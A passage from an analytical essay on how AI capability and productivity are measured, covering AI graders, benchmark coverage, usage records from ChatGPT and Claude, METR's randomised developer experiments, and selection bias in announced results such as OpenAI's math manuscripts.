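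The Center for AI Safety tried to save money in the same way. It built an AI judge that opened and inspected the files as a client would, and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four older models matched the human rate of about 3%. The judge was far too lenient on two newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.3%. For example, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive AI-generated image of a redesigned bathroom, but the actual 3D model was misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look around, which AI agents still do poorly. The judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it may still be useful for comparisons.

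This is a reason for caution about the JobBench scores. Li and colleagues found that their cheap judge agreed closely with a stronger AI model, but two AI judges can miss the same faults. JobBench's narrow criteria make this less likely than a general verdict on quality would.

Evaluators can also drop work that their judge can't handle. According to its *Benchmarking methodology*, Mercor leaves out seven of GDPval's 220 public tasks because they require someone to judge videos or archive files. Omitting so few tasks hardly changes the average, but when many evaluators make the same kind of choice, whole areas of work go untested.

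Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, from October 2026, matched the questions in 29 benchmarks to the US government's list of 923 occupations and 18,797 tasks. Only 924 tasks, or 5%, had five or more test questions, and only 208 occupations had even one such task. Coverage was best in computing and mathematics, at 29 of 36 occupations, compared with only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education and libraries.

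Mercor sells evaluations, so it benefits from a map with many gaps, and its rules make the gaps larger. It counts only public benchmarks that test agents and that models have not yet saturated. A task can therefore appear uncovered because AI already does it too well for the old tests to be useful. But a separate mapping study, summarised in *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, supports the general picture. It found that tests of agents mostly measure software engineering, which makes up a much smaller share of employment than of the tests.

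The government's list is incomplete. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers interviewed workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks that the list lacked. So the share of work with adequate tests is uncertain even if Mercor's matching is perfect.

Even when a benchmark covers a task, it may leave out what makes that task hard in the workplace. *Harder Than the Task*, two of whose four authors work for Mercor, gives the example of a human resources employee who has to work out some colleagues' official start dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the information is spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees. Some of it is confidential, and the sources conflict. Only 118 of 522 prominent benchmarks claim to test any difficulty of this kind, and tasks that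 involve working with colleagues are almost entirely missing.

### The selection that remains

None of these trials drew its tasks at random from all the work people do. The freelancers chose which old projects to sell, and probably preferred tidy ones that they had permission to share and were proud of. Epoch AI's tasks come from one small organisation whose staff study AI. The selection no longer favours AI in any obvious way, and in some places it clearly works against it, as when Epoch AI dropped the chart task. But we can't assume that these opposing biases cancel out.

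Demand for freelance work is also shifting as more people use AI, according to OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork. If clients start doing the easy projects themselves with AI, the projects they still pay freelancers for will be harder on average. A fixed set of projects, most of them from the past few years, will then overstate how much of the remaining freelance work AI can do, even if it measures progress on the old projects perfectly.

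A random sample of finished projects would remove some of these problems, but it would still contain only work that somebody had managed to define and complete. Clients have often worked out what is wrong, what to ask for and what to leave alone before they brief a freelancer. To include that work, evaluators would have to randomly select problems when they first reach employees and follow each one until somebody solves it or gives up.

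## Records of what users ask for and how often it works

Evaluators picked the freelance projects and office tasks in those trials. AI companies have records of the tasks users choose for themselves, and these cover far more work than any benchmark. ChatGPT alone was receiving about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025.

In a July 2025 post for Marginal Revolution, Tyler Cowen proposed using this kind of information to measure AI progress. He would track a basket of things people actually use AI for, such as homework, travel plans and standard legal advice. Statisticians measure inflation in a similar way, by tracking the price of a basket of goods in which each good counts in proportion to what households spend on it. Each use of AI could be weighted by the time people spend on it or, better, by what they would be willing to pay for it.

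Cowen strongly suspected that such an index would show much faster progress since late 2022 than many hard tests suggested, and that future progress would be slower than people expected because many everyday answers were already too good to improve much. Once a model has given correct legal advice, for instance, a more powerful model can't add much.

### What people ask for

Cowen's description of everyday use fits ChatGPT well. In September 2025, the economist Aaron Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI and Harvard published *How People Use ChatGPT*, based on about 1.1 million conversations. Practical guidance, looking things up and writing made up nearly 80% of use, and programming only about 4%. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work. About two-thirds of writing requests were for changes to text the user already had.

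Anthropic (2026) sampled a week of Claude use in November 2025 for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its models. The sample contained a million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer website and app, and a million records from its API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. Computing and mathematics accounted for about a third of the Claude.ai conversations and nearly half of the API records. Fixing software errors alone made up 6% of use on Claude.ai. Of the Claude.ai conversations, 46% were for work, 35% for personal matters and 19% for coursework.

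Even two products from the same company can have very different baskets of tasks. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) found that roughly half the use of Cowork, an agent for office work, was "the work around the work", meaning tasks that are part of many jobs but rarely anyone's main duty. According to The Decoder, these include writing reports, making checklists and preparing presentations, while programmers mostly use Claude Code. An improvement in programming would therefore change an index based on Claude Code a great deal but hardly affect one based on ChatGPT or Cowork.

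### Whether the requests are easy

Anthropic also found that the tasks in its Claude.ai data required an average of 14.4 years of education, compared with 13.2 for all tasks in the US economy. This seems to contradict the idea that people mostly ask AI for easy things, but the figure needs careful interpretation.

Anthropic estimated the schooling from official task descriptions, using a program trained to recognize which descriptions are typical of highly educated occupations. Anthropic weighted the tasks by how many people are employed to do them, so a task counts the same whether it appeared in twenty conversations or twenty thousand. A student's request for help with a ten-line program that won't run may also fall into the same category as a professional's request for help repairing a bank's payment system.

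The average for the whole economy also includes a lot of physical work, such as cooking and loading lorries, that needs little schooling but that a chatbot can't do. Claude's tasks exclude this work, which raises the average schooling they require. But physical tasks are some of the hardest when difficulty is measured by model failure rate, so by that measure their absence makes Claude's task mix easier.

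The conversations look less advanced than the official descriptions. Anthropic had Claude estimate how many years of education a person would need to understand each prompt, and the average was 12.2, or about the end of secondary school. Claude also judged that users could have handled 96% of requests about managing their personal lives and 82% of requests about software development without help. Most of these requests are therefore easy if difficulty is measured by how often people would fail.

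Software requests look harder than requests about personal life when measured by how long a person would take. Claude estimated that a professional would need 3.3 hours for the average software request and 1.8 hours for the average request about personal life. A few very long tasks can pull up an average, but nearly two hours still seems a lot for a request about personal life, which is a reason to be wary of the time estimates.

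The schooling a task requires is a poor guide to how difficult it is for Claude. On Claude.ai, Claude succeeded at 70% of tasks that require less than a secondary education and 66% of those that require a university degree. The figure of 14.4 years of schooling is therefore little help in judging whether users are bringing Claude easy tasks.

### Testing Cowen's predictions

Evidence up to mid-2025 shows steady gains on everyday tasks. Chatterji and colleagues used a program to classify exchanges as good, bad or unclear based on the user's next message. Good exchanges outnumbered bad ones by about three to one in late 2024 and by more than four to one in July 2025. In the MIT study, which comes closer to tracking a fixed set of tasks, success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

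Whether AI is improving faster on everyday requests than on hard tests depends on how we measure improvement. Suppose success on everyday requests rises from 80% to 95%, while success on demanding ones rises from 10% to 50%. Success rose more on the demanding requests, by 40 percentage points against 15, but failures fell by three-quarters on everyday requests and by less than half on demanding ones. Someone who uses AI for everyday requests will probably notice the fall in failures, since it affects how much they have to check.

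Cowen's first prediction holds best for tests on which models scored close to zero for years, because such tests can't measure much progress of any kind. It soon became a poor description of hard tests in general. In the same month that he gave the International Mathematical Olympiad as his example, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores on it. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from a few problems solved to 97.6% over the next 14 months. Scores on a set of everyday requests could not have risen that far, because models could already do most of them.

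This supports the reasoning behind the second prediction, at least for scores. A request that already succeeds 95% of the time can gain only five points. But Anthropic's figures suggest that many everyday requests succeeded less often than that. In November 2025, Claude rated its own work as successful on 78% of requests about personal life and 61% of those about software development. Reliability can also keep improving after a typical answer is good. If a model's legal advice is wrong once in 50 times, a client needs to check it, but if it is wrong once in 5,000 times, the client may reasonably stop checking. An index that records only the success rate would show this change as a rise of less than two points, from 98% to 99.98%.

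Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before, so if progress on everyday tasks does slow down, it won't be because the models have stopped improving.

### When the basket changes

People also bring different tasks as models improve, which is a problem for both predictions. Cowen raised this himself and pointed out that price indices have the same problem. We can use the success rates above to show how much this can matter, assuming that 90% of requests are everyday ones in the first year and 60% in the second.

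| Basket | First year | Second year | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year mix in both years | 73% | 90.5% | 17.5 points |
| Second-year mix in both years | 52% | 77% | 25 points |
| Whatever people actually asked | 73% | 77% | 4 points |

The system improved a lot on both kinds of request, but the company's recorded success rate would have risen by only four points. If demanding requests had grown to half of the total, it would have fallen slightly, to 72.5%.

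On Claude.ai, the mix of tasks has recently moved the other way. The March 2026 edition of the Economic Index (Anthropic, 2026) reports that personal use grew from 35% of conversations in November 2025 to 42% in February 2026, with more questions about topics such as sports results and the weather. Over the same period, the average schooling needed to understand a prompt fell slightly, from 12.2 to 11.9 years. These changes came partly from new users and partly from programmers moving their work to Claude Code, which runs through the API.

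So requests on the consumer website became a little simpler while much of the harder work moved to another product. The June edition, also by Anthropic (2026), notes that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long agentic tasks, and that Anthropic had to change its methods to account for them. Anyone who looked only at the chats could wrongly conclude that people were asking less of AI, because they would miss the harder work that programmers were giving it in the other product.

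The choice of weights could matter as much as the choice of product. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). That equals the monthly fees of 120 people with $20 subscriptions. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so the figure doesn't measure willingness to pay, but it suggests that a basket weighted by money, which Cowen preferred, would contain far more difficult work than one weighted by conversations. His two predictions would then be less likely to hold.

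### Horizons of 3.5 and 19 hours

Anthropic's January report also used its records to estimate something like METR's time horizon. Most of the conversations involved Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a horizon of about two hours on METR's tests. The report estimated 3.5 hours on the API and 19 hours on Claude.ai.

Anthropic got these figures by having Claude read each transcript and judge whether it had completed the task, and how long a person would have taken without AI. Anthropic then sorted the transcripts by type of task, using the O*NET list, calculated the average success rate and average human time for each type, and fitted a straight line to these averages. On the API, success fell from around 60% for tasks of under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and the line crossed 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai, success fell so slowly that the line reached 50% only when Anthropic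 extended it to 19 hours.

Anthropic's summary offers two explanations for why these horizons are longer than METR's. One is that people bring Claude the tasks they are more confident will work. The other is that users split a long task into steps and correct mistakes along the way, whereas METR has the model do the whole task alone.

Users choose which tasks to give Claude, and their choices can change the slope of the line as well as raise the recorded success rates. A ten-hour job takes effort to set up, so people may only do it when the job seems especially suitable, which would raise success on long tasks and make the line flatter. But a 30% chance of saving ten hours is worth the effort of asking, while a 30% chance of saving five minutes may not be. People who reason this way will bring long tasks that are likely to fail, which will make the line steeper.

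Splitting a task has a more predictable effect. Suppose a job has ten steps and Claude gets each one right 90% of the time. If Claude works alone and one mistake spoils the job, it will succeed about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). If a user notices every mistake and asks Claude to try that step once more, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole job about 90% of the time. Claude is no more capable in the second case, so the higher figure is the right estimate of what a person can get done with Claude, but not of what Claude could do unsupervised.

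Anthropic's June report shows how much people contribute in practice. The median chat that produced a blog post or article involved 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. In work-related conversations, people took about one and a half times as many turns on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations as on tasks from the worst-paid third. If users also give more help with longer tasks, that help would keep success rates up on the tasks that would be hardest for Claude to do alone.

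Comparing the API with Claude.ai doesn't fully separate the two explanations. Each API record contains only one request and one answer, so user corrections can't explain much of the difference between 3.5 hours and METR's two hours. Corrections may well explain part of the difference between 3.5 and 19 hours, but the two groups of users also choose different tasks. Companies using the API look for work they can automate, while people on Claude.ai look for work that benefits from discussion.

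### How solid the 19 hours are

The difference between 19 hours and two may not be entirely real, because Sonnet 4.5 did most of the work in Anthropic's sample and also graded it. Anthropic compared Claude's judgments with those of a human researcher on a small set of transcripts and concluded that they were directionally accurate, meaning that they tend to be higher when the true value is higher. That is accurate enough to show that Claude does better on one kind of task than on another, but not to find the exact point at which success falls to 50%.

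The horizon estimated for Claude.ai, the task length at which success falls to 50%, is sensitive to slightly generous grading. Conversations there had an average success rate of 67% and an average task length of 3.1 hours, so a line from that point to 50% at 19 hours falls by about one percentage point an hour. If Claude overrated its success by five points at every task length, the estimated horizon would be nearly five hours too long. With a ten-point overrating, the true horizon would be under ten hours. Purely random grading mistakes would matter less, because they pull every success rate towards 50% and so barely change the task length at which the rate reaches 50%.

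Random mistakes in the time estimates move the point where the line crosses 50%. They mix short tasks in with long ones, which makes the line too flat, so it reaches 50% at a longer task time. Anthropic found that Claude's estimates correlate with the time people spend on software tasks, but software tasks make up a minority of the conversations on Claude.ai.

Averages can also hide the effect of a request's length on success. Suppose that half of debugging requests and half of report-writing requests are short, and that within each type Claude succeeds at 80% of the short requests and 40% of the long ones. The average success rate is then 60% for both types. If debugging requests average three hours and report-writing requests average four, a line through these two points is flat, and someone who saw only the averages would conclude that length makes no difference.

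This problem also appears in Anthropic's API data. The average API request would take a person 1.7 hours, and Claude succeeded at 49% of requests. A straight line fitted to the individual requests would pass through the point where these two averages meet, so it would already be below 50% at 1.7 hours. The published line doesn't fall to 50% until 3.5 hours, probably because it gives rare types of task too much weight compared with common ones such as debugging, which makes up a tenth of API traffic. The 49% success rate may be too low, though, because some records come from the middle of a longer session and may show Claude partway through a job.

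I would therefore not conclude much from the difference between the API estimate and METR's estimate of two hours, which has a wide margin of error of its own. The 19-hour estimate for Claude.ai is harder to dismiss, because it remains much longer than METR's even after a strict correction for generous grading. But the exact number depends on extrapolating a line with a shallow slope, and it describes people working with Claude on tasks they chose themselves.

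### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's March report gives a rough idea of how much the choice of task matters compared with how people use the model. Conversations by people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than those by newer users. The gap shrank to about 3 points when Anthropic compared the two groups within the same narrow type of request, such as valuing a particular company. It was about 4 points when Anthropic also accounted for the model, the country and whether the request was for work.

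So the mix of tasks seems to explain one or two of the five points. Experienced users' prompts needed more schooling to understand, and they used Claude more for work, so they did not get this advantage by sticking to simple requests. They may have learned which demanding tasks Claude handles well.

The rest of the gap could come from better prompting, but it could also arise without any user improving, if less successful users are more likely to quit. Imagine 100 new users, half of whom succeed with 60% of their requests and half with 70%, for an average of 65%. If 40 of the less successful users quit within six months, the average among the remaining 60 will rise to 68.3%. Anthropic acknowledges this problem, which arises because its data don't include people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using Claude. Early adopters may also have been more skilled from the start.

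A later study avoids some of the weaknesses of Claude's self-grading. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and counts a session as successful only if there is verifiable evidence, such as passing tests or code that the user has committed to the project. People succeeded more often when they knew more about the subject they were working on. But on coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded nearly as often as software engineers. Accountants and engineers choose different programs to write, so this doesn't mean an accountant could do an engineer's job with Claude. Committed code may also contain mistakes that the user hasn't noticed.

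### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI has published similar records for its own research staff. In November 2026, it estimated that agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the figures don't isolate changes in capability.

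Sorting tasks by length doesn't solve this problem. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Suppose these were the only two kinds of task and their success rates never changed. If researchers delegated only the writing of serving code in March, the overall rate would be 25%. If monitoring had grown to 39% of the tasks by October, the rate would be 46%. Nearly all of the reported rise could then come from a change in what researchers delegated.

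That is an extreme case, but usage did move somewhat in this direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that the use of agents for monitoring runs increased markedly between January and August, and that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks. This shift would tend to lower the success rate within a band of task lengths, and the true improvement would then be larger than the reported one.

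Supervision may have changed as well. By October, more than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Someone running four agents has less time to interrupt each one. If an agent would have succeeded anyway, leaving it alone means its success counts as unaided instead of assisted, even though the agent is no better. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention, so this effect could have been large.

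Changes in delegation probably don't explain the whole rise, given how much models improved on fixed tests over the same months. OpenAI could find out by saving a random sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March and giving them to the October agents under the same conditions. It could instead publish success rates for each kind of task in both months, which would take less work.

Neither method would cover the tasks that researchers never delegated. Anthropic has tried to include them by estimating the share of all its AI research and development work that Claude leads, weighting each task by human working time. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%. The estimate also relies partly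 on Claude's own ratings. But work that people keep for themselves lowers Claude's share, while OpenAI's success rate excludes it.

### Rankings on the hardest prompts

User selection can also affect comparisons between models. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings, on a scale where a 400-point lead means a model wins ten times as often as it loses. Because visitors choose the prompts, the overall ranking depends on what they ask.

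Easy prompts can hide a large difference between models. Suppose two models answer easy prompts equally well, so each wins half the votes on them, but the stronger model wins 75% of the votes on hard prompts. If a fifth of the prompts are hard, the stronger model wins 55% of all votes and leads by about 35 Elo points. On the hard prompts alone, it would lead by about 190.

Arena introduced a separate ranking for hard prompts in May 2024. A language model checked each prompt against seven criteria, including specificity, domain knowledge and problem-solving. Prompts that met at least six, about a fifth of the total, counted as hard. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, ranked close to an early version of GPT-4 on English prompts overall but well below it on the hard ones. Claude 3 Opus overtook Meta's larger Llama-3-70B on the hard prompts. People who relied on the overall ranking to choose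 a model for difficult technical work could therefore have chosen the wrong one.

The hard-prompt ranking has its own bias, because specific prompts are more likely to qualify. A request such as "our sales are down and I don't know why" may be much harder to handle than a precise question about statistics, but it scores lower on specificity. Visitors may also struggle to tell which of two answers to a hard question is correct, and vote for the one that sounds better.

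## Randomised experiments in which people choose the tasks

Usage records may show that a programmer finished a job with Claude in an hour, but not how long the same programmer would have needed alone. To provide a comparison, researchers running a randomised experiment decide at random whether to allow AI on each task. With many tasks, the two groups are about equally hard, so a large difference in the time they take is probably due to AI.

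The coin toss determines only which tasks get AI, though, not which tasks enter the experiment. If participants choose the tasks, the estimate is fair for those tasks but may be quite wrong for the rest of their work. METR ran into this problem in the second of two experiments with programmers.

### Slower with AI in early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first experiment, with 16 developers who worked on large open-source projects. The developers had been on their projects for five years on average and earned $150 an hour for taking part. Each of them listed real jobs that needed doing, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose the tasks on which AI was allowed. On those tasks, developers could use any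 AI tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers finished 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Beforehand the developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%. METR considers this gap between belief and result better supported than the slowdown itself, because the lower end of the interval is close to zero but far from what the developers believed.

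The figure of 19% comes from a regression:

log(actual time) = a + b × AI + d × log(forecast time without AI) + error.

The variable AI is 1 for tasks on which the researchers allowed AI and 0 for the others, and the change in time is e^b − 1. The equation includes the forecast because random assignment rarely splits 246 tasks into two equally hard groups. Here the tasks with AI allowed happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the forecasts, and a plain comparison of average times would have given a slowdown of 34%.

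Screen recordings and interviews suggest some reasons for the slowdown. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Using AI also slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best, so the slowdown may not apply to programmers who are new to a project.

The tasks were also not a random sample of the developers' own work. Becker and colleagues asked for tasks of two hours or less, and one developer described them as "sampled from the small end" of the usual work. The tasks included no design discussions or reviews of other people's code. Short, well-defined tasks suit both AI and an expert who knows the code very well, so it isn't clear which way this choice shifted the result.

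### The second experiment

METR started another experiment in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code were spreading among open-source developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and that together they supplied more than 800 tasks. METR now paid them $50 an hour.

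| Experiment | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result shows on its own that AI saved time. The change among the returning developers is harder to attribute to chance. If AI's effect had stayed the same and the two estimates were independent, a change from 19% longer to 18% shorter would occur only about one time in forty. This comparison is rough because six of the original sixteen developers didn't return.

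METR nevertheless called its new data an unreliable signal. In a survey, 30% to 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Some developers refused to take part at all, so METR was missing the people who expected most from AI. METR thinks the lower pay contributed to this, but rising expectations of AI mattered more.

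Some developers also failed to finish tasks that the coin toss had assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of theirs. Dropping tasks after the toss can make the comparison unfair even among the tasks that remain, whereas withholding them beforehand does not. Suppose that AI makes no difference and that each group has five one-hour tasks and five five-hour tasks. If developers abandon three of the long tasks in the group without AI, the average there falls from 3 hours to 2.1, and AI appears to make work 40% slower. Adjusting for the forecasts corrects this only if developers could tell in advance which tasks would be long. In the first experiment, developers had left about as many tasks unfinished with AI as without it (six and seven), and those who finished everything still showed a slowdown of 21%.

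Agents also made it harder to measure time. Developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and then found it difficult to say how long the original task had taken.

### How withheld tasks hide a speed-up

A small example shows how much withholding tasks can matter, even if the coin is fair and everyone finishes every task. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks, each of which would take 120 minutes without AI. With AI, 60 of them take slightly longer, at 132 minutes, and the other 40 take only 30 minutes. If the developer submits all 100, the researchers will find that AI cuts the average time from 120 minutes to 91, or by 24%.

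Suppose the developer keeps back 30 of the 40 tasks that suit AI. With AI, the remaining 70 tasks take 117 minutes on average, only 2% less than without AI. If the developer keeps back all 40, AI seems to make work 10% slower.

Withholding long tasks distorts the estimate of total time saved even more. For example, a developer might have nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and one task that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the time for all ten from 38 hours to 20. If the developer withholds the long task, the experiment will show no saving.

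METR's experiment is missing tasks that developers expect AI to do well, whereas in usage records those are the tasks people bring to AI. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much AI helped these developers, though it calls the data very weak evidence for the size of the gain.

A weakness of this argument is that developers withhold the tasks on which they *expect* AI to help, and in the first experiment their expectations were badly wrong. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used METR's published data to check whether expectations had become more reliable. AI reduced the time taken by 6% over the whole sample, by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. So the forecasts contained some information, but perhaps not much. TFD picked the one-hour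 cut-off partly because it gave a larger difference, and didn't estimate the uncertainty.

How much the experiment missed depends on what the withheld tasks were like. Suppose they made up a quarter of all tasks, counting each task equally. If AI would have saved 12% on them, the saving across all tasks would be 7.5%, only slightly more than the 6% on the submitted tasks. If it would have saved 75%, the overall saving would be about 23%. TFD made a similar calculation and got a saving of 20%, assuming that half the tasks and half the developers were missing and that the missing developers gained as much as the one who gained most in the sample. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large speed-up, but the true saving could still be higher, because the withheld tasks may have suited AI better than anything the developers submitted. A list of the withheld tasks, with forecasts for each, would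 have narrowed the range considerably.

### When the researchers choose the tasks

Researchers can prevent withholding by giving everyone the same task. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes an early trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. The researchers asked programmers to build a simple web server as quickly as possible, and those with Copilot were 56% faster. But Becker and colleagues object that building such a server is unlike most software work, and that the model's training data probably contained a lot of similar code. The researchers' choice of task may therefore have favoured AI.

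An experiment from the same year had tasks of both kinds. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. One set of 18 tasks, about developing a new shoe, was within the range of work GPT-4 handled well. Consultants with AI completed 12% more of these tasks and worked 25% faster. The researchers chose another problem to fall outside that range. Consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with details from interviews, and those with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly.

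Dell'Acqua and colleagues could have reported a clear benefit from AI if they had used only the shoe tasks, or a clear harm if they had used only the other problem. They could not calculate the effect on a consultant's whole job because they didn't know how much of it resembled each kind of task. The figures describe a model from 2023, but the general finding has lasted. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, cite later work by Dell'Acqua and colleagues as evidence that the benefits of AI vary widely between kinds of knowledge work.

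### What METR proposed, and results since

METR listed six options for future research in February 2026. It could run shorter and more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, so that fewer people withhold tasks. It could set fixed tasks, or randomise by person, so that each participant does all their tasks either with AI or without it. It could also study records of AI use, ask people about their productivity in carefully worded questionnaires, or keep building tests of what agents can do alone.

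METR (2026) had already tried using records that month, analysing 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff. It used an AI judge to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work, then compared this with the time staff had actually spent. By this estimate, the work would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the productivity gain, because the transcripts leave out everything that staff did without AI. For example, someone who works four times as fast with AI for half the day, and at normal speed in meetings for the other half, gets 2.5 times as much done overall.

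People also take on new tasks when AI makes them quicker. METR asked one staff member about eight pieces of work, and about 47% of the estimated time was for tasks this person wouldn't have done without AI. In its report on a later survey, METR (2026) gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week making a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. In a 40-hour week, that is 4 hours instead of 120. With the other 36 hours included, the week's output would have taken 156 hours without AI. That implies a 3.9-fold speed-up, even though the academic wouldn't have spent three weeks making the website by hand.

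Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) generalise this as an inequality in *Formal Uplift*. The speed-up on the tasks people did before they had AI tends to be the smallest measure, the speed-up on the tasks they do now tends to be the largest, and the gain in the value of their work tends to be somewhere between. METR suspects that the mix of tasks in its own experiments lies between the old and new mixes, which makes the results harder to interpret.

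The survey, which METR ran with 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, fits this pattern. The median worker reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. These are people's own estimates, and in the first experiment such estimates were wrong by about 40 percentage points. Selection is a problem here too, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may have unusual views about AI.

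METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which nobody had to give up AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave each of them eight hours of working time to make the same program run faster. The program gives an AI model extra training. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Participants could not withhold tasks and had no strong reason to refuse to take part. But the pilot measures the advantage of a newer model over an older one, not over working without AI, and it covers only one task, whose result is easy to measure.

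Another experiment, which began in March 2026, randomised people instead of tasks. For Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), researchers recruited social scientists who hadn't yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them two months of access to Claude Code. Over the following six months, this group started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not produce more papers. Because the researchers didn't assign AI task by task, participants had no reason to hide the tasks that suited it.

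The selection of people was still a problem, as METR had warned it would be with this design. Anthropic left out researchers who had already adopted agents, and they may be the ones who gain most. The control group could also use AI, and 35% of that group used it for data analysis, compared with 42% of those who received Claude Code. The experiment therefore measures the effect of offering people an agent, which is probably smaller than the effect of using one. The extra projects may also be ones that researchers would previously have judged not worth starting, and six months is a short time to turn a new project into a paper.

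## Famous successes and the number of attempts behind them

METR's second experiment lacked the tasks that suited AI best, because developers kept them back. Public reports of AI results have the opposite gap, because companies seldom announce their failures. A single solved problem shows that a system can solve a problem of that kind, but to find out how often it succeeds, we also need to know how many problems it tried.

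Around the start of August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science by an internal version of its Astra model. The company had picked problems that it said had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, remarked that there was no information on how many other problems OpenAI had paid to attempt without solving. A month later theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on the social network Mathstodon, passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500, which would mean a success rate of 2%. The rumour may be wrong, but nobody could check it from the ten proofs, which would look the same if the model had tried only ten problems.

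OpenAI had been frank about this kind of selection a year earlier, in *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025). The paper describes, among other cases, how GPT‑5 identified the likely cause of a puzzling change in immune cells from an unpublished chart and supplied the idea two mathematicians needed to finish a proof. OpenAI called these cases "curated illustrations" and "not a systematic sample", and added that they did not show all the ways the model fails, a warning that most lists of AI successes should also carry.

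### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and this time it also said how many problems the model had attempted. The manuscripts cover 372 open problems, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the success rate was about 9%. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

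The 372 successes include partial results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of these problems, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%, or about 100. The remaining 10% must be other kinds of progress. If only full solutions count, the success rate falls from 9% to about 6%.

A partial result can still be important. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the points within a certain strip where a particular function equals zero lie on the strip's central line. The model proved that none of them lies in the outermost eighth of the strip on either side, where nobody had previously been able to exclude more than a narrowing sliver. That is still some way short of the hypothesis, but the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that a person who had proved this result would win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours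 in mathematics.

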